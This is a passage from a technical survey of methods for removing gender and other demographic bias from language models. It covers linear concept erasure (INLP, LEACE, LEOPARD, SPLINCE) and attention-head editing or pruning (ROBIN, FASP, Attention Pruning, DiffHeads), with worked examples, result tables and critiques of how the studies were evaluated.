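| Man, medicine | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Woman, law | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Man, law | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The women's mean is (0, 1) and the men's is (0, −1), so δ points along the second number. A perpendicular projection deletes that number, including the information about occupation in it. LEACE uses the correlation between the two numbers. The second minus the first equals g exactly, so LEACE subtracts g from the second number and leaves t. Its average squared change is half that of the projection.

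INLP fails here in a different way. The best classifier for gender also uses the second number minus the first, but projecting out that direction leaves the women's mean at (0.5, 0.5) and the men's at (−0.5, −0.5), so gender is still partly predictable. A second round would remove the only dimension left, along with the information about occupation.

The same thing happens in real models. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech (noun, verb, etc.) from BERT, a classifier could still beat guessing after 20 rounds of INLP had removed 360 dimensions. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. They also erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, fitting each layer's edit after applying the earlier ones. LEACE raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while a perpendicular projection raised it to 3.24. Language models rely far more on grammar than on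 gender, so these results don't predict how much erasing gender would raise the loss, but they do show the advantage of LEACE's slanted projection over a perpendicular one.

### What remains after erasure, and what it costs

Groups with equal means can still be spread out differently. If half the women have a value of −2 and half have a value of 2, while all the men have 0, the means are equal and the value doesn't help any linear predictor, but a rule that classifies anyone far from zero as a woman is always right.

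To measure how much of this hidden information survives, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, trained small neural networks to recover gender after LEACE and after three methods meant to stop nonlinear classifiers from detecting it. Two of these methods, FaRM and KRaM, train a neural network to transform the representations so that those of the same gender spread out.

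The third is their own method, LEOPARD, which learns a perpendicular projection that makes the two groups' whole distributions match. This is called density matching. Let k(x, x′) be a similarity that is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. LEOPARD minimises

average k within group A + average k within group B − 2 × average k between the groups

With a Gaussian similarity, the measure's true value is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In practice, the method missed some strong linear signals, so the better version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

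| Method | GloVe: gender recovered | GloVe: word similarity | Bias in Bios: gender recovered | Bias in Bios: occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100.0% | 0.70 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 96.3% | 0.69 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.57 | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.58 | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 51.8% | 0.64 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | – | 53.5% | 33.5% |

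The similarity score is the correlation with human ratings of 196 word pairs. LEOPARD kept 125 of 300 dimensions for GloVe and 150 of 768 for Bias in Bios.

LEACE costs almost nothing here, but it also hides almost nothing from a neural network. FaRM hides most of the gender information and loses 24 points of occupation accuracy, more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Some loss is unavoidable. Women and men are unevenly distributed across occupations, and a representation with no trace of gender would force predictions into demographic parity, which has the minimum price that Zhao and Gordon derived. But FaRM's loss was probably larger than necessary, since LEOPARD left gender slightly harder to recover and kept ten more points of accuracy. (FaRM did better on another measure in the paper, which reflects how much effort a classifier needs to recover gender.)

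The similarity score is an imperfect check for damage. It rose to 0.73 in a version of LEOPARD that removed only 25 dimensions, and Ravfogel and colleagues saw a similar rise on another word-similarity test after INLP. A stable score could therefore mean that some improvement offset some damage.

The purpose of making gender unrecoverable is to make predictions fairer. To measure fairness, researchers compare the shares of women and men in each occupation that the classifier labels correctly, such as the shares of female and male surgeons it labels as surgeons. They combine the differences for the 28 occupations into a single gap by taking the root mean square. This gap is a partial test of equalised odds. All the results below use BERT representations, but the set-ups differ, so each edit is comparable only with its own baseline.

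| Edit | Occupation accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Before INLP | 80.9% | 0.184 |
| After INLP | 75.2% | 0.095 |
| Before LEACE | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |
| Before FaRM and LEOPARD | 79.5% | 0.156 |
| After FaRM | 55.6% | 0.073 |
| After LEACE and LEOPARD, 250 dimensions kept | 70.1% | 0.106 |

FaRM's small gap is hard to interpret because the classifier is so much worse. The LEACE result is more puzzling. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations undid about two thirds of the improvement in the gap, even though LEACE had removed the linear information about gender from them.

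INLP brought a larger improvement than LEACE with a refitted classifier, perhaps because Ravfogel and colleagues targeted gender information within occupations. They had noticed that gender can be unpredictable across a whole dataset but still predictable among, say, nurses, so in each round they trained the gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation. But they also removed more, using 300 classifiers where LEACE removed a single direction, so either difference could explain the smaller gap.

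### Equal averages and unequal decisions

Linear guardedness equalises average scores, which is weaker than equalising decisions. Suppose three women have scores of −1, −1 and 2, and three men have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are zero, but a classifier that accepts everyone with a positive score accepts one woman and two men.

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) asked what a classifier's final decisions can reveal about gender. Log-linear models, such as logistic regression, turn linear scores into probabilities. A representation is log-linearly guarded if no such model can use it to predict gender noticeably better than a guess that ignores it.

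For yes-or-no decisions, they bounded the difference in how women and men are treated, using a version of guardedness based on accuracy. Suppose women and men are equally numerous and no linear classifier can predict gender with accuracy above 1/2 + ε. Then the rates at which any linear classifier gives women and men a yes differ by at most 2ε. If the rates differed by d, someone could guess gender from the decision alone and be right with probability 1/2 + d/2, so d cannot exceed 2ε. The bound holds even if gender correlates strongly with the correct answer.

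It breaks down when there are more than two possible answers. Imagine women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and equally many men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so a logistic model trained to predict gender learns nothing. Now take a classifier for four occupations with these scores:

x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂

The classifier chooses the occupation with the highest score, which identifies the quadrant. Everyone with the first or third occupation is a woman and everyone else is a man, so the predicted occupation reveals gender completely. Choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score is linear.

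Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell then looked for such leaks in Bias in Bios. After linearly erasing gender, they trained classifiers solely to produce labels that revealed it. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the gender information. These labels were not occupations, so the experiment shows what an adversary could build, and an ordinary occupation classifier may leak much less. In their tests with real pairs of occupations, the leak was small. But the full task has 28 occupations, so the guarantee for yes-or-no decisions doesn't cover it.

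### Preserving the signal for the task

If most nurses in a dataset are women, the direction for "nurse" overlaps with the direction for gender, and erasing one weakens the other. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a projection that avoids this, now known as SPLINCE (SPLICE in one version of the paper). It has to satisfy two conditions:

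PΣₓ,gender = 0 and PΣₓ,task = Σₓ,task

SPLINCE removes all covariance between the representation and gender, as LEACE does, while leaving the representation's covariance with the task label unchanged. Of the projections that do both, it makes the smallest average squared change to the representation. No such projection exists if the gender and task directions coincide, since the same direction can't be both deleted and preserved.

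Holstege and colleagues also proved that the choice of projection often makes no difference. If two projections delete the same direction, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions after either. In the two-dimensional example, both the perpendicular projection and LEACE leave t intact, and a new classifier can recover it from either result. The choice matters if the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model, or if the refitting uses regularisation.

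They tested the regularised case on Bias in Bios with a simpler task, predicting whether someone is a professor. They varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being male in the training sets, and kept the two unrelated in the test set. As the correlation grew stronger, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the combination of gender and occupation with the worst results.

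For the fixed case, they edited the last layer of three Llama models and measured what influences the choice between "he" and "she". The numbers below are the factors by which the odds of "he" change when a word's stereotype score or factual gender score rises by one unit, so a factor of 1 means no influence. For example, "plumber" has a high stereotype score, and "waiter" has a higher factual score than "waitress".

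| Model | Influence | No edit | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual gender | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual gender | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual gender | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both edits nearly eliminated the influence of stereotypes, leaving a slight effect in the opposite direction. SPLINCE retained more factual gender information than LEACE in every model, but the influence of factual gender on the models' behaviour still changed, rising by more than half in the Llama 2 models and falling by almost a third in Llama 3. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, and they have no theory of when preserving this covariance is the best choice.

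### Erasing gender overall or within each occupation

LEACE and SPLINCE both equalise the average representations of all women and all men. That is the wrong target if fairness means treating women and men in the same occupation alike. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the two goals conflict whenever the erased attribute is associated with the task.

A second small example shows the conflict. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, with three quarters of the women in medicine and three quarters of the men in law. The representation is (t, g), so the first number, t, gives the occupation perfectly and contains no information about gender beyond what the occupation reveals. The table shows the effect of three edits on t.

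| Biography | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE | Erasure within occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, medicine | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Man, medicine | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Woman, law | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Man, law | −1 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −1 |

Before the edit, women and men in the same occupation have the same score, but the women's average is 0.5 and the men's is −0.5 because more of the women are in medicine. To make the averages equal, LEACE lowers every woman's score by 0.5 and raises every man's by 0.5. The score now depends on gender as well as occupation, so a woman in medicine looks less like a medic than a man in medicine does. SPLINCE stretches the scores to restore the strength of the occupation signal, which also increases the difference between women and men in the same occupation.

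The general argument is equally simple. Take a linear score whose average depends on occupation but, within an occupation, not on gender. The averages for women and men then differ by

β × (average score in medicine − average score in law)

where β is the share of women in medicine minus the share of men in medicine. Global linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, either the score says nothing about occupation or it differs by gender within at least one occupation. More powerful erasure doesn't help. He and colleagues prove a matching result for representations that are completely independent of the attribute, which is the ideal that FaRM and density matching approximate.

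What to erase therefore depends on the fairness criterion. Demographic parity requires erasing gender across the whole population, while equalised odds requires erasing it within each occupation. For equalised odds, He and colleagues adapt LEACE to remove only the differences between gender groups with the same task label. Gender can then be inferred only to the extent that occupation predicts it (final column of the table).

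Their experiments use images, not text. The most realistic one involved detecting a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray while hiding the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. They scored classifiers by the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's score on the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, while the adapted version reduced it only to 0.865. Both hid the tube about equally well among patients with the same diagnosis. Attackers trying to detect the tube, some of them neural networks, scored 0.771 after LEACE and 0.767 after the adapted version, compared with 0.870 before.

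A common check would have missed this leak, because a linear classifier trained to find the tube in the LEACE-edited data scored exactly 0.5. In face photographs, most of the 85 attribute pairs were only weakly associated, and the adapted version's advantage over LEACE on the main task was not statistically significant overall.

The proof may explain why refitting the occupation classifier after LEACE brought back so much of the gap in Bias in Bios. The gap is measured between women and men in the same occupation, but LEACE equalises women and men across all occupations together. If an occupation has an uneven gender balance, a representation that keeps a linear signal for that occupation after LEACE must also keep some linear information about gender, either among its members or among everyone else. Training INLP on one occupation at a time was an early attempt to equalise women and men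 within occupations. Erasing gender within all 28 occupations at once would be harder than anything He and colleagues tried. Their tasks had two possible answers, and their method estimates a separate direction for each answer, so it would need enough women and men in every occupation.

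## Deleting whole attention heads or only part of their output

Most of the erasure methods above edit a representation after the model has built it. An engineer can also edit the attention heads that help build it, most simply by setting a head's output to zero. But this removes all of the head's functions, and a head that reacts strongly to gendered pronouns may also help the model keep track of who "she" is. ROBIN, Jahan's method, instead subtracts four dimensions of a head's output and keeps the rest. Jahan compared it with zeroing on BERT, GPT-2, and their compressed versions, DistilBERT and DistilGPT-2, which have half as many layers.

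### Ranking the heads

ROBIN needs pairs of sentences that differ only in gender. Jahan made 1,584 pairs from WinoBias by replacing every gendered pronoun with its opposite. For each sentence, the model assigns the pronoun a probability p, and the loss is −log p. The gradient of this loss with respect to a head's attention weights shows how strongly small changes in those weights would affect the loss. ROBIN records the size of the gradient, g, for every head and sentence, and averages it in two ways:

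G = average of g

C = average of g²

Squaring gives extra weight to heads that react strongly to a few sentences. ROBIN standardizes both averages across heads, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and adds them. It then edits the k heads with the highest totals.

ROBIN computes gradient sizes separately for the "he" and "she" sentences and averages them. The resulting score measures how much a head affects the prediction of a pronoun, not how much it favours one pronoun over the other, so a head that only helps the model expect a pronoun could rank high. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, objects more generally that nobody has shown that the scores used to select such heads measure bias.

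### Finding and subtracting the subspace

For each chosen head, ROBIN takes up to 400 sentence pairs and records the head's output at the words that differ between the two sentences. In GPT-2, that output is a list of 64 numbers. ROBIN then subtracts one sentence's output from the other's to get a difference vector d.

If changing the gender always moved the output in the same direction, one direction would be enough to describe all these vectors. In practice they spread over several, so ROBIN stacks them as the rows of a matrix and computes its singular value decomposition. The first direction this produces is the vector v of length one that maximises the sum of (v · d)² over all pairs. The second does the same among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. ROBIN keeps the top four as the rows of a matrix V. At run time, it replaces the head's output x with

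x′ = x − VᵀVx

The four numbers in Vx measure how far x extends along each of the four directions. Multiplying them by Vᵀ gives a vector of 64 numbers, which the edit subtracts from x. In the common formula, both zeroing and ROBIN are removals, with λ = 0 and c = 0. They differ in P, which covers all 64 dimensions for zeroing and only the four directions for ROBIN.

Applying the edit to 20 heads slowed the models by 7 to 11%, but building it into the weights of the next step would avoid the slowdown.

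The difference vectors come from sentences in which the pronoun has changed. The four directions may therefore capture the fact that a text says "she", along with any stereotype. As in the earlier pronoun example, losing that information would barely change perplexity.

### Results for 20 edited heads

Jahan edited between 1 and 20 heads. Twenty heads are 14% of the total in BERT and GPT-2, and 28% in the two compressed models. Jahan used two versions of zeroing, one ranking heads by G alone and the other by C alone. The gap in the table is the difference in pronoun probability described earlier, in percentage points. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text, and for BERT and DistilBERT it is the pseudo-perplexity described earlier.

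| Model | Measure | No edit | Zeroing, ranked by G | Zeroing, ranked by C | ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Gap | 15.34 | 10.50 | 10.50 | 9.78 |
| GPT-2 | Perplexity | 71.35 | 96.31 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | Gap | 14.65 | 4.49 | 4.18 | 6.95 |
| DistilGPT-2 | Perplexity | 126.23 | 311.88 | 250.00 | 135.29 |
| BERT | Gap | 45.97 | 20.73 | 27.08 | 19.14 |
| BERT | Perplexity | 12.11 | 13.43 | 15.93 | 11.98 |
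| DistilBERT | Gap | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.51 |
| DistilBERT | Perplexity | 13.56 | 25.16 | 25.16 | 14.48 |

On GPT-2, ROBIN reduced the gap slightly more than zeroing did, and it raised perplexity by 6%, compared with 35% for zeroing. ROBIN also did better on both measures on BERT. On the compressed models, zeroing left a smaller gap but raised perplexity far more than ROBIN did. On DistilGPT-2, zeroing roughly doubled perplexity or raised it even more, while ROBIN raised it by 7%.

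Some of zeroing's smaller gaps may reflect this damage, because the gap shrinks whenever both pronouns become less likely. When perplexity doubles, the geometric mean probability of the correct word halves. If the probabilities of "he" and "she" fell by the same factor as those of other words, zeroing would reduce the gap on GPT-2 from 15.34 to 11.4 without changing the model's preference. The measured gap was 10.50, so general damage could account for most of the improvement. The same calculation for ROBIN predicts a gap of 14.5, far above the 9.78 that Jahan measured. This check is rough, because pronouns may not follow the average.

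### How much of the difference comes from the operator

ROBIN differs from the two zeroing methods in both how it ranks heads and how it edits them. On GPT-2 and DistilBERT, however, the ranking probably made no difference. Zeroing gave the same gap, perplexity and StereoSet results under both rankings, to two decimal places, so the two rankings almost certainly selected the same 20 heads. If they did, ROBIN selected them too, because a head that scores higher than another on both G and C also scores higher on their standardised sum. The results for these two models are therefore close to a direct comparison of the two edits on the same heads. On GPT-2, subtracting the subspace added 4 points of perplexity, and zeroing added 25.

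The other two models provide weaker evidence. For each, the two rankings' top-20 lists share at least 15 heads, but the few that differ affect the results. On DistilGPT-2, switching rankings changed the perplexity after zeroing by 62 points. ROBIN and the better version of zeroing were 115 points apart, so the operator probably explains most of the difference. On BERT, switching rankings changed the gap by 6.35 points, while ROBIN beat the better version of zeroing by only 1.59, an advantage small enough that the choice of heads could explain it.

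Even with the same heads, it isn't clear which property of the operator helps. Zeroing affects more dimensions, but it also sets them to a poor value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zeroing removes a head's average output as well as the part that varies with the text. Li and Janson found that most of the harm from zeroing a typical component in GPT-2 came from using zero as the replacement value. Replacing the output with a better constant might therefore have closed much of the gap with ROBIN.

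The choice of constant seems to matter less in some larger models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) edited the five heads most important for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing them reduced scores on a set of school maths problems by 40.6%, and replacing them with their averages reduced scores by 36.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of problems.

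Jahan did not test substituting average values, either for the whole head or within the four dimensions. Subtracting four random directions from each head would be another useful control, because if the gap fell just as far, the singular value step would have contributed nothing.

The evidence that ROBIN reduces bias is weaker than the evidence that it preserves fluency. Jahan acknowledges using the same WinoBias pairs to rank the heads, fit the subspaces and measure the gap. The number of directions came from a trial on BERT, the model with the largest reduction in percentage points. The results are averages over three runs, without confidence intervals.

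The improvement did not appear on StereoSet, which was not used to fit the edit. ROBIN moved the overall stereotype score further from 50 on all four models, for example from 60.2 to 61.7 on GPT-2. With 2,106 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about two points, so these shifts are too small to show harm. Most of StereoSet is also about race, religion or professions, which an edit fitted to pronouns is unlikely to affect. But the results provide no evidence that the benefit extends beyond WinoBias. All four models are also small and date from 2018 or 2019, and none was trained to follow instructions, as current assistants are.

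### Searching for heads to delete

Zeroing might also do less damage with a better choice of heads. The versions that Jahan tested choose heads by their effect on pronouns and don't protect the heads that the model needs for ordinary language. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues had already added such protection in their method FASP, described in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023).

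FASP uses a different measure of bias. The model continues prompts such as "Hi, I'm a gay father", and a classifier rates the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The bias score adds up how far each group's average toxicity T_g lies from the average over all groups, T̄:

bias = Σ |T̄ − T_g|

If prompts about trans fathers produced an average toxicity of 0.6 and prompts about gay fathers 0.8, the score would be 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The gender prompts mostly concern identities such as non-binary, transgender and queer, so their score measures something very different from the gap between "he" and "she".

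Zayed and colleagues deleted one head at a time and recorded the change in bias and in perplexity. They protected the heads that mattered most for perplexity, about 30% of the total in five of their six models. They then deleted the remaining heads that contributed most to bias. This reduced gender bias by 8% on Llama 2 and by 19 to 39.5% on the other models. Choosing heads by bias alone usually reduced bias further but often raised perplexity beyond an acceptable level.

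FASP's weakness is that the effect of deleting several heads is not the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. For example, two heads may do the same job, so that deleting either one is harmless but deleting both is not. *Attention Pruning* (Dasu, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches over sets of heads. Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads, which gives 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets, and testing one set takes about 13 minutes.

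To speed this up, they trained two small "surrogate" networks for each model. The input is a list with a 1 for each deleted head and a 0 for every other head. One network predicts the bias score, and the other predicts perplexity. The training examples came from deleting random sets of heads from the real model and measuring the results, between 27,000 and 57,000 times per model. The surrogates can assess about 2,940 sets per second, which makes a method called simulated annealing practical:

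1. Start with a random set of heads to delete.
2. Choose one head at random, and add it to the set or take it out.
3. Use the surrogates to compute the cost of the new set, ε × bias + (1 − ε) × perplexity, with both quantities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
4. If the cost is lower, accept the new set. If it is higher by Δ, accept it anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T).
5. Lower the "temperature" T a little and repeat, keeping a record of the best set so far.

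The temperature lets the search escape sets that no single change can improve. A change that raises the cost by 0.02 has an 82% chance of acceptance at T = 0.1 but only 14% at T = 0.01, so the search explores widely at first and becomes more selective later. After three hours, Dasu and colleagues deleted the best set from the real model and measured it again, so the final results don't rely on the surrogates' predictions. The search needs only an ordinary desktop computer, but collecting about 27,000 examples and training the surrogates took about 1,900 GPU hours.

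Each cell in the next table gives the gender bias score, then perplexity. The last column shows the percentage change in each under Attention Pruning.

| Model | No edit | Random heads | FASP | Attention Pruning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 / 65.3 | 0.333 / 100.7 | 0.310 / 78.2 | 0.288 / 74.9 | −33% / +15% |
| GPT-2 | 0.402 / 43.6 | 0.292 / 56.3 | 0.270 / 58.1 | 0.255 / 52.1 | −37% / +19% |
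| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399 / 35.6 | 0.168 / 54 million | 0.221 / 47.2 | 0.241 / 41.9 | −40% / +18% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.435 / 17.4 | 0.406 / 17.4 | 0.339 / 19.4 | 0.285 / 18.5 | −34% / +6% |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.446 / 11.7 | 0.379 / 14.6 | 0.288 / 13.2 | 0.264 / 13.2 | −41% / +13% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.400 / 6.8 | 0.377 / 9.5 | 0.342 / 6.8 | 0.316 / 7.2 | −21% / +6% |

Attention Pruning beat FASP on both measures in four of the six models. The comparison somewhat favours Attention Pruning, because Dasu and colleagues chose the number of heads for FASP to delete by minimising bias, regardless of the effect on perplexity. On GPT-2, the difference in bias between the two methods was smaller than the variation between runs.

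### When deleting random heads looks fair

Deleting random heads from GPT-Neo 125M gave the lowest bias score in the table, but it also broke the model. Bias fell by 58%, more than with either targeted method, while perplexity rose to 54 million from 36. Dasu and colleagues observe that meaningless text has low bias by default. If the prompts about every group lead to the same gibberish, the toxicity classifier has no difference to detect.

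An automated search can lower the bias score by ruining the model's ability to predict text if its objective measures only bias. When Dasu and colleagues left perplexity out of the objective, the search on GPT-Neo 125M found a set of heads with a bias score of 0.196 and a perplexity of 20 million. With perplexity included, the bias score was 0.236 and the perplexity was 41.9.

Deleting individual weights can have a similar effect. When *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) removed half of each model's weights at random, stereotype scores were about a third, the level expected by chance, in every category of bias.

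Comparing Attention Pruning with random deletion also helps show how much of the reduction comes from choosing the right heads. On GPT-2, random deletion reduced the score by 27%, about three quarters of the reduction from Attention Pruning. The fraction was just over a third on GPT-J and about a quarter on Llama-2, so the choice of heads seems to matter more in the larger models. These fractions are approximate because Dasu and colleagues reported the best result from several random sets, which differed in size from the chosen sets. Alam makes a similar complaint about random controls in this literature.

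A coherent model can also get a lower bias score without treating groups more equally. If every group's toxicity falls by half, so does the bias score, even though the ratios between groups stay the same. In *FORGE*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared Attention Pruning on GPT-2 with their own method of rewriting weights, which reduced bias further with less loss of fluency. Attention Pruning reduced average toxicity by 66.0% and the bias score by 73.9%. A uniform 66.0% fall in toxicity would have lowered the bias score by the same percentage, so most of the improvement could come from milder text for everyone. Milder text may well be desirable, but it doesn't by itself remove a disparity between groups. Dividing the bias score by average toxicity would separate the two effects.

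In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) zeroed whole attention heads in five more recent models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They looked for heads that promote stereotypes about nationalities, such as the idea that people from a certain country are always late. Another language model then rated the stereotypes in the generated text from 0 to 3. On Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 12 random heads reduced the average rating from 1.49 to 1.22, and zeroing 12 chosen heads reduced it to 1.09 or 1.14, depending on the selection method. Zeroing random heads therefore achieved at least two thirds of the reduction that zeroing chosen heads did. On Mistral-7B, it achieved only 30 to 38%.

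In a separate test, Islam and colleagues zeroed 30 chosen heads, and MMLU scores fell by 0 to 5 percentage points. The damage was much milder than in DistilGPT-2, but 30 heads are only 3% of the total in Llama-3.1-8B.

None of these studies combined a careful search for heads with partial removal. On GPT-2, Attention Pruning could delete up to 28 heads and raised perplexity by 19%, while Jahan's zeroing deleted 20 and raised it by 35%. The comparison is loose because the two studies computed perplexity differently, as their baselines of 43.6 and 71.35 show, but it suggests that ROBIN was compared with a fairly weak form of deletion. A stronger test would zero the heads that Attention Pruning selects in one copy of the model and subtract only a subspace of their output in another. It would also need the same bias measure for both copies, since a method that narrows the gap between "he" and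 "she" may not reduce toxic text.

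## Do "bias heads" measure bias?

Deleting random attention heads often lowers a model's bias score, so a lower score after deleting a chosen set does not show that those heads carried bias. In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed DiffHeads, which seems to offer better evidence. It compares how active each head is in biased and unbiased answers, and deletes the heads that stand out only in the biased ones. Alam repeated the procedure on the same two models and found that the choice of heads depended heavily on how the question was worded, and that deleting them did not make the models fairer.

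### How DiffHeads chooses heads

Han and colleagues use 2,516 forced-choice questions about age, race, gender and other attributes, such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women". For each question, one prompt tells the model to answer directly without reasoning, and another adds "Let's think step by step". Across eight models, an average of 51.8% of direct answers were unfair, compared with 9.4% of step-by-step answers.

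Another language model judges the answers. An answer is fair if it refuses to choose or gives a neutral explanation, and unfair if it picks a group or contains discriminatory content. DiffHeads then works as follows:

1. Pool the answers from both styles and divide them into a fair set and an unfair set.
2. Score every head on each set, and standardise the scores within each layer.
3. Find the heads that rank in the top k for unfair answers but not for fair ones, and set their output to zero.

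The score for one answer is

S = average over the answer's words of max(0, u · v)²

where u is what the head adds to the residual stream at a given word, and v is an average direction taken from the first few words of the answer. A head therefore scores high if it pushes the model toward the answer that the model actually gives. Nothing in the formula refers to groups or stereotypes, so any connection with bias has to come from the comparison between the two sets.

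Han and colleagues believe that a few heads in late layers produce biased answers and stay mostly inactive during step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary test on Qwen2.5-7B, deleting the suspected heads changed the unfairness rate by up to 18 points for direct answers and 60 points for step-by-step answers. Deleting "fair" heads changed these rates by at most 2 and 7 points. These are absolute changes, so they don't show whether the answers became fairer, but in the text Han and colleagues describe the larger changes as increases in unfairness.

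The main results show a reduction. The table gives the percentage of direct answers that the judge called unfair. In the two-message version, the user asks who is more trustworthy, then names the groups in the second message.

| Model | Format | No edit | Random heads | DiffHeads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One message | 57.9% | 68.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One message | 31.7% | 27.7% | 10.8% |
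| Llama-3.1-8B | Two messages | 47.5% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two messages | 83.1% | 85.3% | 53.6% |

The average unfairness rate fell by 49.4% for direct answers and 40.3% for step-by-step answers. Qwen's accuracy on school maths problems fell slightly, from 92.9% to 91.1%. Llama's fell from 86.3% to 82.1%, and its accuracy on a version of MMLU fell from 58.8% to 52.1%. Han and colleagues call this degradation minimal, but if guessing gives 25% on the MMLU test, Llama lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. They also did not measure the quality of the answers to the fairness questions, and a drop in that quality could distort the unfairness score.

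### The gap between direct and step-by-step answers

Alam used 60 questions to choose the heads and 80 new ones to test the edit. A fixed set of rules, checked against human labels, replaced the judge model. Under these rules, an answer counted as unfair if it committed to one group, fair if it declined or hedged, and unclassifiable if it did neither.

The difference in behaviour replicated. On Qwen, 80.0% of direct answers and 22.5% of step-by-step answers were unfair. On Llama, the figures were 77.8% and 16.7%. These rates leave out unclassifiable answers, which made up a third or more of the step-by-step answers on both models.

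Much of the unfairness came from the prompt's instruction to play a persona. In a separate check on Qwen, 96.7% of direct answers were unfair with the persona and 18.0% without it. When Alam removed the persona from the questions used to choose heads, only 5 of 60 direct answers were unfair, too few for DiffHeads to compare with the fair ones.

Step-by-step reasoning also doesn't reliably make answers fairer in other formats. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) gave models a third option, such as "Cannot be determined", which was always correct. On StereoSet questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose it 81.6% of the time when answering directly and 74.5% after reasoning. On BBQ, however, reasoning raised an earlier Llama model's score from 43.2% to 76.1%. The large gap that DiffHeads relies on may therefore be specific to prompts that press the model to choose.

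### Do the scores reflect answer length?

The "bias heads" might just be heads that are active in short answers. In the answers that Alam used to choose heads on Qwen, unfair answers averaged 34.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) and fair ones averaged 104.8. A model can name a group in a few words, but a refusal usually includes an explanation.

To check, Alam ignored the fairness labels, split the same answers by length, and measured how much higher each head scored on long answers than on short ones. This difference had a correlation of −0.950 on Qwen and −0.768 on Llama with the original measure, unfair minus fair. The heads that scored higher on unfair answers were nearly the same as those that scored higher on short ones. Further checks, including weaker personas and a fixed number of scored words, also pointed to length.

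Alam then varied answer length directly by asking Qwen the same 60 questions with two new prompts, one with instructions to state its choice and explain it in detail and the other with instructions to answer in one short sentence. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, which were rare in the original data. The ten heads stayed the same.

| Prompt | Labelled answers | Correlation of score with length | Correlation of score with unfair label |
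|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60 | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step by step | 40 | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed | 60 | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | +0.725 |

With all four prompts combined, the correlation with length was still −0.758. Within individual prompts, the correlation with length ranged from strongly negative to positive, while the correlation with the unfair label was always positive. Alam relies most on the short-sentence prompt, where length explained only 1% of the variation in scores. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those answers averaged ten tokens and varied little in length, so length was unlikely to explain much of the variation.

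The ranking of the prompts by score is more convincing, because a head that tracked answer length could not produce it. Scores were high for the shortest answers (about 10 tokens) and the longest (about 384), but low for the detailed answers in between (about 165).

The prompt the model received explained 64% of the variation in scores. Length alone explained 43%, the fairness label 27%, and the two together 52%. The prompts differed in wording, instruction position and answer format, so it's unclear which of these the heads responded to.

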